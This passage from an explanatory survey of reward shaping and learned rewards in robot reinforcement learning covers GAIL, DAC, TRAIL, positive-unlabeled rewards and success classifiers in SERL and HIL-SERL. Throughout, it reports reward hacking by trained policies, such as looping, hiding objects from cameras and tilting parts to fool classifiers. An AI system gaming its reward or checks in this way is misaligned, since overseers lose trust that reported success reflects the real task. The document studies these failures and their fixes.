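Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the original one, even though the bonus isn't a potential. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that attempts have a fixed length, and that the algorithm counts how often each state and action occurred at each step of successful and failed attempts. Under these assumptions, a robot that fails must at some point make a move after which it can no longer succeed in the time left. No earlier success can have included that move from that state at that step, so it earns the minimum bonus, as does every later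 move. If the robot had instead gone on to succeed, it would have earned at least as much bonus, plus 1 for success.

The result is compatible with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because it makes extra assumptions about the task. Its guarantee is also weaker than that of potentials, which preserve every best policy. Here, some policies that tied for best under the original reward may no longer be best.

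Tsao and colleagues used one classifier for all steps and did not give it the elapsed time as an input. That weakens the argument against hovering, since a promising state might score well however long the robot stayed there. But attempts in which the robot hovers until time runs out are added to the failure set, and as they accumulate, the classifier should lower its score for those states. A fixed bonus for resembling demonstrations is not corrected in this way. On one simulated task, the robot learned faster when the failure set contained only failures than when successes were mixed in, which supports using failures this way.

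The bonus made training much faster. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, it raised the final success rate above 80 per cent, both with DSRL and with residual policies. Tsao and colleagues then trained a real arm to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. The arm succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on all three tasks, while training on the success reward alone did not improve its performance on the first two. A variant that treated the first attempts as fixed demonstrations and took its positive examples only from them did worse in the simulated kitchens. When the robot learned from scratch with 200 human demonstrations, the method did no better than training on a discriminator reward without the task reward.

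Another approach is to train one general model to judge progress on many tasks. *Large Reward Models* (2026) adapts a model of images and text to estimate progress from individual camera frames, and uses these estimates to improve policies first trained by imitation. If engineers use the estimate itself as the reward at every step, a robot could collect reward by keeping the scene looking almost finished. Using the estimate as a potential would remove that incentive, provided the engineers handle the ends of attempts correctly.

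### When the task reward is wrong

Turning a shaping reward into a potential makes its faults much less harmful. If Popov and colleagues had done this with their grasping reward, the arm would have gained at most 0.25 for flipping the brick, and would then have lost a little at every step it left the brick upside down. The arm could still have got stuck at that stage for a while, but the best policy would not have included flipping the brick.

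A potential-based bonus cannot correct a fault in the task reward, however, because the theorem guarantees that the bonus preserves the best policy under whatever reward the engineers started with. In the earlier two-block example, holding the upper block in place was worth about 1 more than letting go and risking a fall. A potential built from demonstrations in which people always let go would lower the value of both actions by the same Φ(s), so holding would keep its advantage no matter how good the demonstrations were.

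A plain bonus could reverse this. If a successful release earned an extra 0.06 at every later step because the open gripper resembled the demonstrations, letting go would gain about 1.1 and become the better choice. But this works only because the bonus can change which policy is best, and for the same reason the bonus favored hovering when the task reward was sound. Engineers who add a bonus to guard against unknown faults in the task reward therefore accept some risk that it will introduce one.

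The method of Tsao and colleagues could worsen the effects of a faulty success test, because the classifier would learn to reward the steps that lead to an exploit. A buffer of the robot's own successes could do similar harm. Engineers can include human demonstrations among the initial successes, but the demonstrations' share of the examples shrinks as the robot adds its own attempts.

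## Experiments in which the whole reward is learned from demonstrations

Every method so far has kept a reward that someone specified, along with any faults in it. Engineers can instead learn the whole reward from demonstrations. This comes closest to Clark and Amodei's suggestion for the boat race, because it leaves no game score to exploit. But experiments have shown that a learned reward can also favour the wrong behaviour, or give the robot almost no guidance.

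### How adversarial imitation works

Older methods for learning a reward from demonstrations, known as inverse reinforcement learning, looked for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour scored best. Many were slow because they had to train a policy on each candidate reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained the reward and the policy together. In their method, GAIL, the reward comes from a discriminator that learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the robot's. This is the only reward in GAIL, whereas AMP later combined a reward of this kind with a task reward.

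Let D(s,a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step, action a in state s, came from a demonstration. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the step came from the robot.) Each round of training then has four stages:

1. The robot runs its current policy and records its steps.
2. The algorithm adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum of two averages, log D(s,a) over the demonstrated steps and log(1 − D(s,a)) over the robot's steps.
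3. Each of the robot's steps receives the reward r = −log(1 − D(s,a)).
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy slightly to increase this reward.

With natural logarithms, the reward for a step is about 0.11 when the discriminator outputs 0.1, 0.69 when it outputs 0.5, and 2.30 when it outputs 0.9.

The best possible discriminator depends only on how common each step is in the two sets of data:

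D = p_demo / (p_demo + p_robot)

If the robot takes an action in some state as often as the demonstrator does, D is 0.5 for that step. Ho and Ermon show that, with a perfect discriminator, the ideal policy visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the demonstrator. D is then 0.5 everywhere, so every action earns the same reward. Their analysis also assumes, unrealistically, that attempts never end.

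"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks, with trained programs as demonstrators. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of demonstration data tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

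Ho and Ermon suggested that starting from a cloned policy would reduce the amount of practice needed. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained policies, and found very little gain on most tasks. The cloned policy usually got worse quickly because its first updates relied on an untrained critic and discriminator. Replaying demonstrations also helped much less than it does with a sparse task reward, probably because a discriminator already gives the robot a reward at every step.

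In principle, GAIL can prevent the exploit in which an arm holds the upper block in place and never lets go. Demonstrators open the gripper, so a discriminator that receives the gripper's position should learn to give a low score to a finished stack with the gripper still closed. Replay and potential-based bonuses can't do this, because they keep the faulty task reward.

### A reward for going round in circles

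The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so a robot can gain by prolonging an attempt. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate this with three positions: a start, a middle and a goal. The demonstrator moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal, which ends the attempt. Suppose the robot instead goes back from the middle to the start once before finishing. The best discriminator for separating these two routes gives the following rewards:

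| Move | Share of demonstrator's moves | Share of robot's moves | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the two routes earn

direct: 0.693 + 0.990 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The backward move earns nothing, but it lets the robot repeat a move that does. Kostrikov and colleagues give the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, using base-10 logarithms, but the detour still earns more than the direct route. For the direct route to earn more, the first move's reward would have to be less than about 2 per cent of the last move's.

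Retraining the discriminator does little to stop the looping. If the robot turned back ten times before finishing, the last move would become rarer in its data, and the reward for that move would rise to about 2.5. But going back and forth forever from the middle position would be worth about 34.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that the problem doesn't depend on this particular layout. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward R for the demonstrator's action and nothing for any other. One step from the goal, finishing earns R. Alternating between a wrong action and a right one earns

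γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618, and engineers usually set γ well above 0.9. The robot can therefore exploit the reward even when the demonstrations and the discriminator are perfect. In the boat race, such a reward would be low for circling in a lagoon that human players never visited, but going back and forth along the course could yield a higher total than finishing.

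Kostrikov and colleagues saw the failure on a simulated Kuka arm. People used virtual reality to record 600 demonstrations of two tasks, reaching a chosen block as fast as possible and pushing one block next to another. With the reward −log(1 − D), the arm completely failed to reproduce the demonstrations.

An alternative reward, log D, has the opposite fault. It is never positive, so the robot can increase its total reward by ending the attempt early, which a walking robot can do by falling over.

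The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 at every step. The robot therefore received the same reward for each step until it fell, which ended the attempt. It reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behaviour cloning, although its training used no demonstrations. A good score on this kind of task is therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned anything from its demonstrations.

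### Giving the end of an attempt a value

Looping earns the robot more reward than finishing because the algorithm implicitly assigns zero value to everything after an attempt ends. Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DAC, learns this value instead. It adds an imaginary state to the end of every demonstration and robot attempt, marks it with a flag, and treats the robot as staying there forever. The discriminator scores this state like any other, so a robot that finishes sooner starts collecting the end state's reward sooner.

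If the end state earns 0.693 per step in the three-position example, reaching it two steps earlier gives the direct route an extra 0.693 × (0.980 + 0.970) ≈ 1.35. The detour gained only 0.66, so the direct route now earns more reward.

With DAC, the Kuka arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. The end state may not account for the whole improvement, because the published algorithm also uses a different reward formula. Orsini and colleagues isolated the end state's effect more clearly. In five of their ten tasks, attempts could end early and better policies lasted longer. Without the end state, −log(1 − D) did much better on these tasks than the other formulas, which suggests that the robots were learning largely from the bias rather than by imitation. This advantage disappeared when the researchers added the end state.

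DAC's repair, however, sends every attempt to the same end state, whether it succeeded or failed. Jena and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds where an attempt could end in several ways. In one, opening any of four doors ended the attempt, but only the red door counted as success. Their version of DAC learned poor policies in these worlds because much of the expected reward came from the end state, which the agent could reach without succeeding. A robot arm might have the same problem if an attempt ended either when it inserted a part or when it dropped the part on the floor.

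Jena and colleagues proposed a different formula:

r = log D − log(1 − D)

This is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when D is below. In their ideal case, a wrong action now gives a reward of −R and the following right action gives only γR, so looping loses reward for any γ below 1. The formula outperformed the alternatives in the grid worlds with several endings.

In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), Wang and Li compared this formula with seven others on standard simulated tasks, without a learned end state. On a scale where 1 is the expert's performance, it scored about zero on three walking and hopping tasks, while −log(1 − D) scored above 1 on all three. Kostrikov and colleagues had described a likely cause: early in training, the discriminator easily recognises an untrained robot, so most steps earn a negative reward and the robot learns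 to end the attempt. On a running task where attempts could not end early, the choice of formula made almost no difference.

The best formula therefore depends on how attempts end and whether ending is good or bad. Engineers who learn the whole reward from demonstrations still have to supply this information or make sure the discriminator can learn it.

### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

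A discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, whether or not it matters to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this problem with simulated arms and discriminators that took camera images as input. For each task, people steered the arm through 100 demonstrations. The researchers used the true task reward only to evaluate the results.

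An arm trained with ordinary GAIL learned to lift a red block, but failed when the scene also contained two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green. The discriminator had memorised the initial positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. It could recognise a demonstration from those positions alone, so the robot's attempts got low scores however well it handled the red block. General methods for preventing memorisation can't fully solve this, because a useful discriminator has to locate the red block, and the same ability lets it locate the others.

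The problem gets worse as the robot improves. At first, the robot moves aimlessly while the demonstrator lifts the block, so the discriminator can separate them by what happens to the block. Once the robot starts lifting the block too, the discriminator is still trained to tell them apart, so it relies more on other differences, such as the position of the blue block. The reward becomes less informative, and the robot may lose the skill it has just learned.

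Żołna and colleagues made two changes. First, they ended each practice attempt soon after the robot seemed to succeed. This kept completed tasks rare in the robot's data, so the discriminator could still classify them as typical of demonstrations.

The second change used the first ten images of each demonstration and each attempt. Neither the person nor the robot has done anything useful by then, so any feature that separates these images must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classified at least half of these images correctly, the algorithm reversed the discriminator's training objective on them, which made the discriminator unlearn the features it had used. Żołna and colleagues call the method with both changes TRAIL.

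TRAIL matched the demonstrators' performance on all four of the main tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana-shaped object and inserting a block. An arm trained on the true sparse reward, with demonstrations in its replay buffer, learned only the lifting task. The learned reward worked better than the true one here, probably because it gave the arm feedback at every step instead of only at the end.

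Further tests compared TRAIL with GAIL that used only the first change, ending attempts early:

- When the gripper's colour differed between the demonstrations and practice, as it might after wear on a real robot, GAIL became worse at lifting. TRAIL did better than the demonstrators.
- When practice with the extra blocks began from the positions in the demonstrations, GAIL improved greatly. This is good evidence that memorised positions had caused its failure.
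- When people recorded 25 new demonstrations, GAIL's discriminator scored them below 0.5, as if they came from the robot, while its scores for the original demonstrations approached 1. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores.

TRAIL also relied on random changes to the images during training, such as cropping and altered brightness. Without them, its score with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10, out of 200. The first images also don't show irrelevant cues that appear later. If the lighting changed halfway through each demonstration, for example, the discriminator could still learn to use that change.

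In an extreme test, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave 1 to every demonstrated image and 0 to every image from the robot. On simple lifting, the arm still earned about half as much true reward as with TRAIL. This is probably because the demonstrations were in its replay buffer, so the critic could learn that demonstrated states were valuable. With the extra blocks, the arm learned nothing.

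### Rewards for dropped and hidden objects

Irrelevant cues make it hard for a robot to earn reward. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019), Xu and Denil also studied the opposite problem, in which a learned reward is too easy to earn. They fitted reward models to recorded trajectories in which every state was scored with the simulator's true reward. The recordings came from a policy at different stages of its training, from random movement to expert behaviour. The reward models received only camera images, while the policies received the exact state of the simulation.

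The policies trained on these models exploited them in three ways. A simulated two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving. An arm that was supposed to lift an object dropped it after the gripper had left the cameras' view, and kept receiving a high reward. Another arm, which was supposed to stack blocks, hid all the objects from the camera.

The last two resemble the case of OpenAI's grasping robot, except that the images were unlike the reward model's training data rather than misleading to people. The recordings showed successful lifts, failed lifts and random movement, but presumably included few images without a visible gripper. The model still assigned a reward to such images, and when that reward was too high, reinforcement learning trained the policy to produce them.

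A common precaution is to train several reward models from different random starting points and use their lowest prediction. This works if the models make different mistakes, since one is then likely to give a low score. On the walking task, the precaution helped at first, but the policy soon got worse. All the models had learned from the same recordings, and none was reliable in the states the policy had reached. On the lifting task, the precaution made little difference.

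Xu and Denil instead trained a classifier to recognise states where the reward model could be trusted, using the states the model was fitted to as positive examples. The policy's own states could not all serve as negative examples, because many resembled the recordings and had accurate scores. GAIL has a similar problem because it labels every step by the robot as a failure, even after the robot has learned the task.

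Positive-unlabeled learning avoids this by treating the robot's data as a mixture in which a share η is positive. Let L₀ be the classifier's average loss on a set of examples if their correct label is "negative". For the mixture,

L₀(robot) = η L₀(positive) + (1 − η) L₀(negative)

Nobody has a set of purely negative examples, but rearranging the equation gives their contribution:

(1 − η) L₀(negative) = L₀(robot) − η L₀(positive)

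The algorithm can calculate both terms on the right from its data. It adds this estimate to η L₁(positive), the loss on the positive examples with their correct label, and trains the classifier to minimise the total. A true loss can't be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorising examples, so the algorithm limits how far below zero the estimate can go.

The robot receives the predicted reward only if the classifier's output for a state is above 0.5. With this rule, the lifting arm's reward fell to zero as soon as the gripper left the view. Policies trained this way did about as well on the lifting task as policies trained on the true reward.

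The classifier also keeps the robot close to the recorded behavior, because the robot can earn reward only in states that resemble the recordings. It would therefore give no reward for a useful strategy that looked very different. It also would not correct a reward model that was wrong about familiar states, such as one that ignored which of two familiar objects the robot had stacked.

### Choosing the share of successes

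Xu and Denil applied the same method to GAIL, treating demonstrations as examples of success and the robot's attempts as a mixture of successes and failures. The new discriminator kept recognising demonstrations not seen in training, while the ordinary one increasingly rejected them. The arm learned to lift almost as well as the expert, and it stacked much better than with ordinary GAIL, though not perfectly.

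They set η by hand, and for these GAIL experiments they used 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. When they tried lower values on the lifting task, the discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure, including new expert demonstrations. With higher values, it tended to classify everything as a success.

The correct value of η also changes during training, because a better policy produces a larger share of successes. Xu and Denil kept η fixed and left a principled way of choosing it to future work. They could tell which values worked because the simulator provided the true reward. Engineers who learn a reward because they cannot measure success reliably would find η harder to tune.

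### Too much reward or too little information

The learned rewards in these experiments fail in two ways. Sometimes the reward is too high for the wrong behaviour, as with looping or a hidden object, and the robot exploits it. Other times the reward contains too little information about the task, as when a discriminator judges attempts by the position of an irrelevant block, and the robot fails to learn.

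Overestimated and underestimated rewards can look alike if researchers measure only success. On Xu and Denil's lifting task, the plain reward model and a version with an ordinary discriminator led to similar performance, but the plain model greatly overestimated the reward, while the other underestimated it. The plain model had to give less reward in unfamiliar states, while the other version's discriminator had to reject fewer states.

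Researchers could tell these errors apart because the simulator provided the true reward. They could check at every stage of training whether the learned reward was too high or too low. They could also train another policy on the true reward to see how much using the learned one reduced performance, and test a discriminator on new successes and failures. On a physical robot, someone usually has to judge the outcomes before researchers can make these checks.

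A comparison with the true reward also shows how much room for improvement remains after the repairs. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, compared several learned rewards using 8,000 recorded attempts per task by a simulated arm. They treated a small number of successful attempts as demonstrations and the rest as unlabelled data. Attempts lasted 400 steps, and the arm scored 1 for each step at which the task was solved. The table gives the average scores on two of the four tasks.

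| Reward used in training | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 312 | 300 |
| Learned, with positive-unlabeled learning | 214 | 257 |
| Learned, with TRAIL's early images | 224 | 178 |
| Learned, with neither repair | 173 | 232 |
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |

Both repairs improved performance on sliding, though neither came close to the performance achieved with the true reward. TRAIL's repair made performance on the banana task worse. These policies learned only from the recordings and never practised during training, so they could not search for new states where the reward was too high. The experiment is therefore a better test of how informative the rewards were than of how easily a robot could exploit them.

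Results from simulation also depend on whether people or trained programs gave the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues tested both and found that the ranking of methods changed. With the learned end state, log D − log(1 − D) worked best for demonstrations by programs, and −log(1 − D) for demonstrations by people. The experiments by Ho and Ermon and by Xu and Denil used only trained programs as demonstrators, so their exact rankings may not hold for human demonstrations.

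### Discriminator rewards in 2025 and 2026

Discriminator rewards are still common, but many systems combine them with a task reward. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) describes AMP as widely adopted for walking and whole-body control. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) applies the idea to robot arms that use tools, adding a reward learned from videos of people to the task reward. The task reward keeps the robot working towards the task when the discriminator is uninformative.

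Uninformative rewards may still be a problem when a discriminator supplies the whole reward. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea trained simulated players of Klask, a table game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a peg and hit a ball into the opponent's goal. The GAIL player drifted passively towards the centre. To find out why, the researchers varied only the distance between the peg and the ball in recorded expert situations. The discriminator correctly rated closer positions as more expert-like, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. With GAIL's usual formula, this would change the reward by only about 0.04.

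Sohm and colleagues caution that this narrow range may not have caused the failure. The GAIL player moved its peg at its limit of 1 metre per second almost all the time, while the program that served as the expert was limited to 0.2 metres per second. The discriminator might therefore have separated them by speed alone. That explanation isn't fully convincing either, because speed should have made the two very easy to distinguish, yet the discriminator was right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time.

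A more successful example is *TAD*, in which Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a large policy that acts on camera images and written instructions to put an object on a plate in simulation. The demonstrations were recordings of a more capable policy, the teacher. The discriminator compared only the positions of the robot's joints at single moments, and the policy received no task reward. The share of attempts in which the object reached the plate at some point rose from 26.2 to 76.6 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for the teacher.

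In an early version, the discriminator also received the robot's actions. It distinguished the teacher from the student with an accuracy of 0.998, but the student didn't improve. Neither weakening the discriminator nor using joint positions alone helped. Success rose to 68.8 per cent only when Zhu and Wang made the policy's updates 25 times larger while keeping the same discriminator design. The runs also differed in length, and Zhu and Wang didn't repeat them with different random seeds, but the result suggests that a policy can fail to improve even when its reward is informative.

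The final policy's reward still relied on joint positions, which don't show where the object is, so an arm that made the right movements with an empty gripper could earn the same reward as one that moved the object. In one test of an earlier checkpoint, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The final policy had the object on the plate at the end of 58.6 per cent of attempts, 18 percentage points below the share in which the object reached the plate at some point. For the teacher, the difference was 16.5 points, so the student may have learned part of this behaviour from the teacher's demonstrations.

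## Training on physical robots and the models that judge success

Training on a physical robot has no simulator to record where every object is, so a person, a sensor rule or a trained model has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. That judgment becomes the reward. If the judge accepts something other than the finished task as success, the robot can learn to do that instead.

### Four kinds of judge

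A person can judge success by almost any standard, including ones that are hard to write down, but has to watch every attempt and can judge only what is visible. The humanoid robot in ResFiT learned from a person's judgments of whether each attempt succeeded.

A sensor rule takes almost no computation and always applies the same standard. To reward inserting a component into a circuit board, *SERL* used the gripper's position, assuming that the gripper held the component rigidly. That assumption can fail. In later work by some of the same researchers, pressing slightly too hard on a memory card could tilt it in the gripper, so the gripper might reach the right place while the card was crooked. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that a closed gripper may not have a secure grip.

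A success classifier takes camera images and estimates the probability that one particular task is done. It can detect things that the arm's own sensors miss, but engineers have to collect new examples and train a new classifier for every task.

A general-purpose reward model takes a written instruction and a video, and scores how well the robot is doing. Developers usually build one by adapting a large vision-language model using recordings of many robots. The resulting model can score tasks that were not in its training data, but its error rate on a new task is unknown until someone measures it.

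Both kinds of trained model usually learn from recordings of people controlling robots, so demonstrations help define the reward as well as train the policy.

### Twenty demonstrations and a classifier

*SERL* packages RLPD's half-and-half batches with software for rewards, resets and arm control. Training on each task began with 20 demonstrations.

| Task | Judge | Training time | Successes in 100 trials |
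|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a circuit-board component | gripper position | 20 minutes | 100 |
| Routing a cable into a clip | classifier | 31 minutes | 100 |
| Moving an object between bins | classifier | 105 minutes | 100 |

The last training time covers two policies, one that moved the object to the second bin and one that brought it back so that nobody had to reset the scene. Each policy needed its own reward.

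Reinforcement learning succeeded ten times as often as policies cloned from 100 demonstrations on the circuit board, five times as often with the cable and 1.7 times as often with the bins. Researchers at the University of Washington then used the software to train their own arm to insert a peg. Training took 19 minutes, and the arm succeeded in all 100 trials.

The software can turn a classifier's output p into the reward

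r = log p

The reward, ln p, is about −4.6 when the classifier's estimated probability of success, p, is 1 per cent, −0.69 at 50 per cent and −0.01 at 99 per cent. The robot can therefore earn more reward by finding any scene that raises p, whether or not it has done the task. *SERL* calls this reward exploitation and offers an existing method, VICE, as a fix. VICE adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's negative examples and retrains the classifier after each round.

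Suppose the robot finds an odd camera view that the classifier scores at 99 per cent. Once the robot has visited it repeatedly, the view is common among the negative examples and absent from the positive ones, so retraining lowers its score. VICE also labels the robot's real successes as failures, as GAIL does, but these resemble the positive examples and so keep a moderate score. If a failure and a success look the same on camera, retraining can't separate them. *SERL* doesn't compare training with and without VICE, so its experiments don't show how much exploitation VICE prevents.

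### Human corrections during practice

HIL-SERL, the method that Res-HIL's developers used for comparison, adds human corrections. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Engineers choose cameras that show the task and crop the images to the relevant area.
2. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes.
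3. Engineers train the classifier. If it makes mistakes, they may collect more examples of the kind it got wrong. The finished classifier is usually more than 95 per cent accurate on test images.
4. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
5. The robot practises. The classifier gives a reward when it judges the task complete and nothing otherwise, and the person takes over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck or goes badly wrong.

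The corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the practice buffer, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice buffer. The person intervenes often at first, then less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because this makes the critic's estimates too high early in training.

The method reached 100 per cent success on every task. The table shows results for some of these tasks, alongside those of cloned policies trained on a similar amount of human data.

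| Task | Training time | Cloned policy | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Cloned policies succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average across the tasks. The robots trained with reinforcement learning were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for the cloned policies. The robot learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations without corrections, because a person couldn't usefully intervene in the middle of a whip stroke.

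Some details suggest that the classifiers rewarded the right thing. The USB task counted as done only if the gripper had released the plug, which rules out the exploit of holding an object in place. The computer also started up after the robot had carried out all four motherboard tasks in sequence, a check that doesn't depend on any classifier.

Even so, 95 per cent accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, a classifier that labelled every image a failure would be 83 per cent accurate. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would make 60 mistakes in 1,200 images. If all 60 were false positives, it would accept 6 per cent of the failure images as successes.

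The classifier also has many chances to make a mistake. A robot that acts ten times a second produces 150 images in a 15-second attempt. If the classifier had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each image of failure, independently of the others, it would accept at least one image in 78 per cent of failed attempts. At 0.1 per cent, it would do so in 14 per cent. Neighbouring images look alike, so real errors come in clusters and affect fewer attempts than this calculation suggests, but the error rate per image still understates the risk per attempt.

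When a person takes over to correct the robot, the algorithm receives better actions, but the classifier still scores them, so the correction doesn't directly repair the reward. A person who notices a false positive has to stop and add examples to the classifier's training data.

### Deliberate near misses

In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) put more work into the classifier. Their robot received a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Unlike log p, this reward doesn't increase when the output rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and it gives the robot no guidance below the threshold.

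A higher threshold generally means fewer false positives but more missed successes. It doesn't help when the classifier confidently mistakes a failure for success. Johannsmeier and Narang therefore collected such failures before training the policy. For each task they used about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure, including parts that were only half inserted, parts seated unevenly, and memory cards touching the wrong slot. They report that these examples reduce false positives, but they didn't train a policy without them to measure the effect. The classifier stayed fixed once practice began, so it couldn't learn from new kinds of failure that the policy produced.

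*PAKT* builds on HIL-SERL but has people guide the arm by physically pushing it, while software keeps the arm's speed and acceleration within the policy's limits. A new controller also makes the robot's own movements more accurate.

After 20 demonstrations per task, the robot trained with *PAKT* inserted a memory card in 98 per cent of attempts, compared with 88 per cent for HIL-SERL, averaged over five training runs each. In single runs on fitting a busbar, a metal strip that carries power, *PAKT* succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts and HIL-SERL in 85 per cent. Both methods reached at least 99 per cent on the other two tasks. *PAKT* also needed 62 to 86 per cent fewer interventions. A version with the new controller but the old hand-held device nearly matched the full system's success rates and speed, so the controller probably accounts for most of the gains in both.

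One operator, who knew which method was in use, gave all the demonstrations and corrections. HIL-SERL's 88 per cent on the memory card task is also lower than the 100 per cent its developers reported.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts from 20 demonstrations and uses human corrections to shape the critic's estimates around the actions people chose. This could push the robot more strongly towards human behaviour, whereas a better classifier changes which outcomes earn reward.

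### Training from one demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, automated the corrections instead. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the gripper's position with a moving section of a single recorded demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres, the system moves it back to within 5 millimetres of the recorded path, unless this would send it back to an earlier part of the task. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

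With AutoSERL, the robot learned six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up objects and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each task. With 20 demonstrations and the same training time, SERL succeeded in 0 to 20 of 50 attempts. HIL-SERL needed 6 to 70 minutes to reach 50 out of 50. In these comparisons, the objects always started in the same places, but AutoSERL also beat SERL in a test that varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres.

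These automatic corrections keep the robot near the demonstrated path during practice. They would interrupt an exploit that moved the gripper far from that path, but not one that left a plug a few millimetres short. In the main experiments, the system switched the corrections off after the robot completed an attempt with fewer than ten of them. When Liu and colleagues left them on for the drawer task, performance peaked and then got worse.

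The final policy could depart from its demonstration. On the plug task, it finished in 54 steps, while the demonstration took 99.

In AutoSERL, a program corrects the robot but a person still judges whether each attempt succeeded, whereas in HIL-SERL a person corrects the robot and a classifier judges success. Even a human judge needs a definition of success. For hanging up a spoon, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the spoon's hole touched the curved part of the hook. That definition doesn't require the spoon to stay there after the hand lets go.

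### How a false positive becomes a habit

Suppose a robot is learning to insert a memory card. In 50 per cent of attempts it tries to push the card fully in, and 60 per cent of those attempts succeed. In another 5 per cent of attempts it leaves the card at a tilt that looks like success on camera. The remaining 45 per cent achieve nothing. The classifier accepts 95 per cent of real insertions and 95 per cent of tilted cards, and correctly rejects every other failure.

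Trying to insert the card then earns a reward 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 per cent of the time. Tilting it earns a reward 95 per cent of the time. As a simple model of learning, suppose that each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it was rewarded:

new share ∝ old share × chance of reward

| Rounds of training | Attempts that tilt the card | Success according to the classifier | Real success |
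|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 62% | 51% |
| 5 | 56% | 78% | 26% |
| 10 | 94% | 93% | 3% |

After one round, real success has risen and training seems to be working. By the tenth, the robot almost never inserts the card, even though the reward has risen throughout. The unchanged classifier would have correctly judged 94 per cent of the original robot's attempts, but it correctly judges only 10 per cent of the trained robot's.

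This kind of failure requires an error that the robot can reproduce. If the classifier accepted a random 5 per cent of all failures, no failure would earn more than 5 per cent of the possible reward on average, and inserting the card would remain the better choice. The tilted card is different because training can make the movements that produce it more likely.

The example also assumes that the robot never gets better at inserting the card. If demonstrations and corrections quickly raised its success rate from 60 to 100 per cent, both behaviours would earn a reward 95 per cent of the time. The robot might still prefer the tilt if it were quicker, because with *PAKT*'s discount factor of 0.97, a reward ten steps sooner is worth about 36 per cent more.

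### Judging a general policy

A separate classifier for each task is inconvenient for a policy that follows many instructions. Developers have begun to adapt the methods above to such policies. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), ConRFT fine-tunes them with behaviour cloning and a learned critic, while HAPO uses human interventions to steer them away from poor movements.

The company Physical Intelligence worked on the same problem in 2025 with π*0.6, a general policy that improves from experience. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes π*0.6 as trained with a value function that estimates how far the robot is from its goal. Such an estimate can credit progress before the task is complete, but it still depends on what counts as reaching the goal. If the training data labelled half-inserted plugs as finished, the value function would also score the states leading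 to them as progress.

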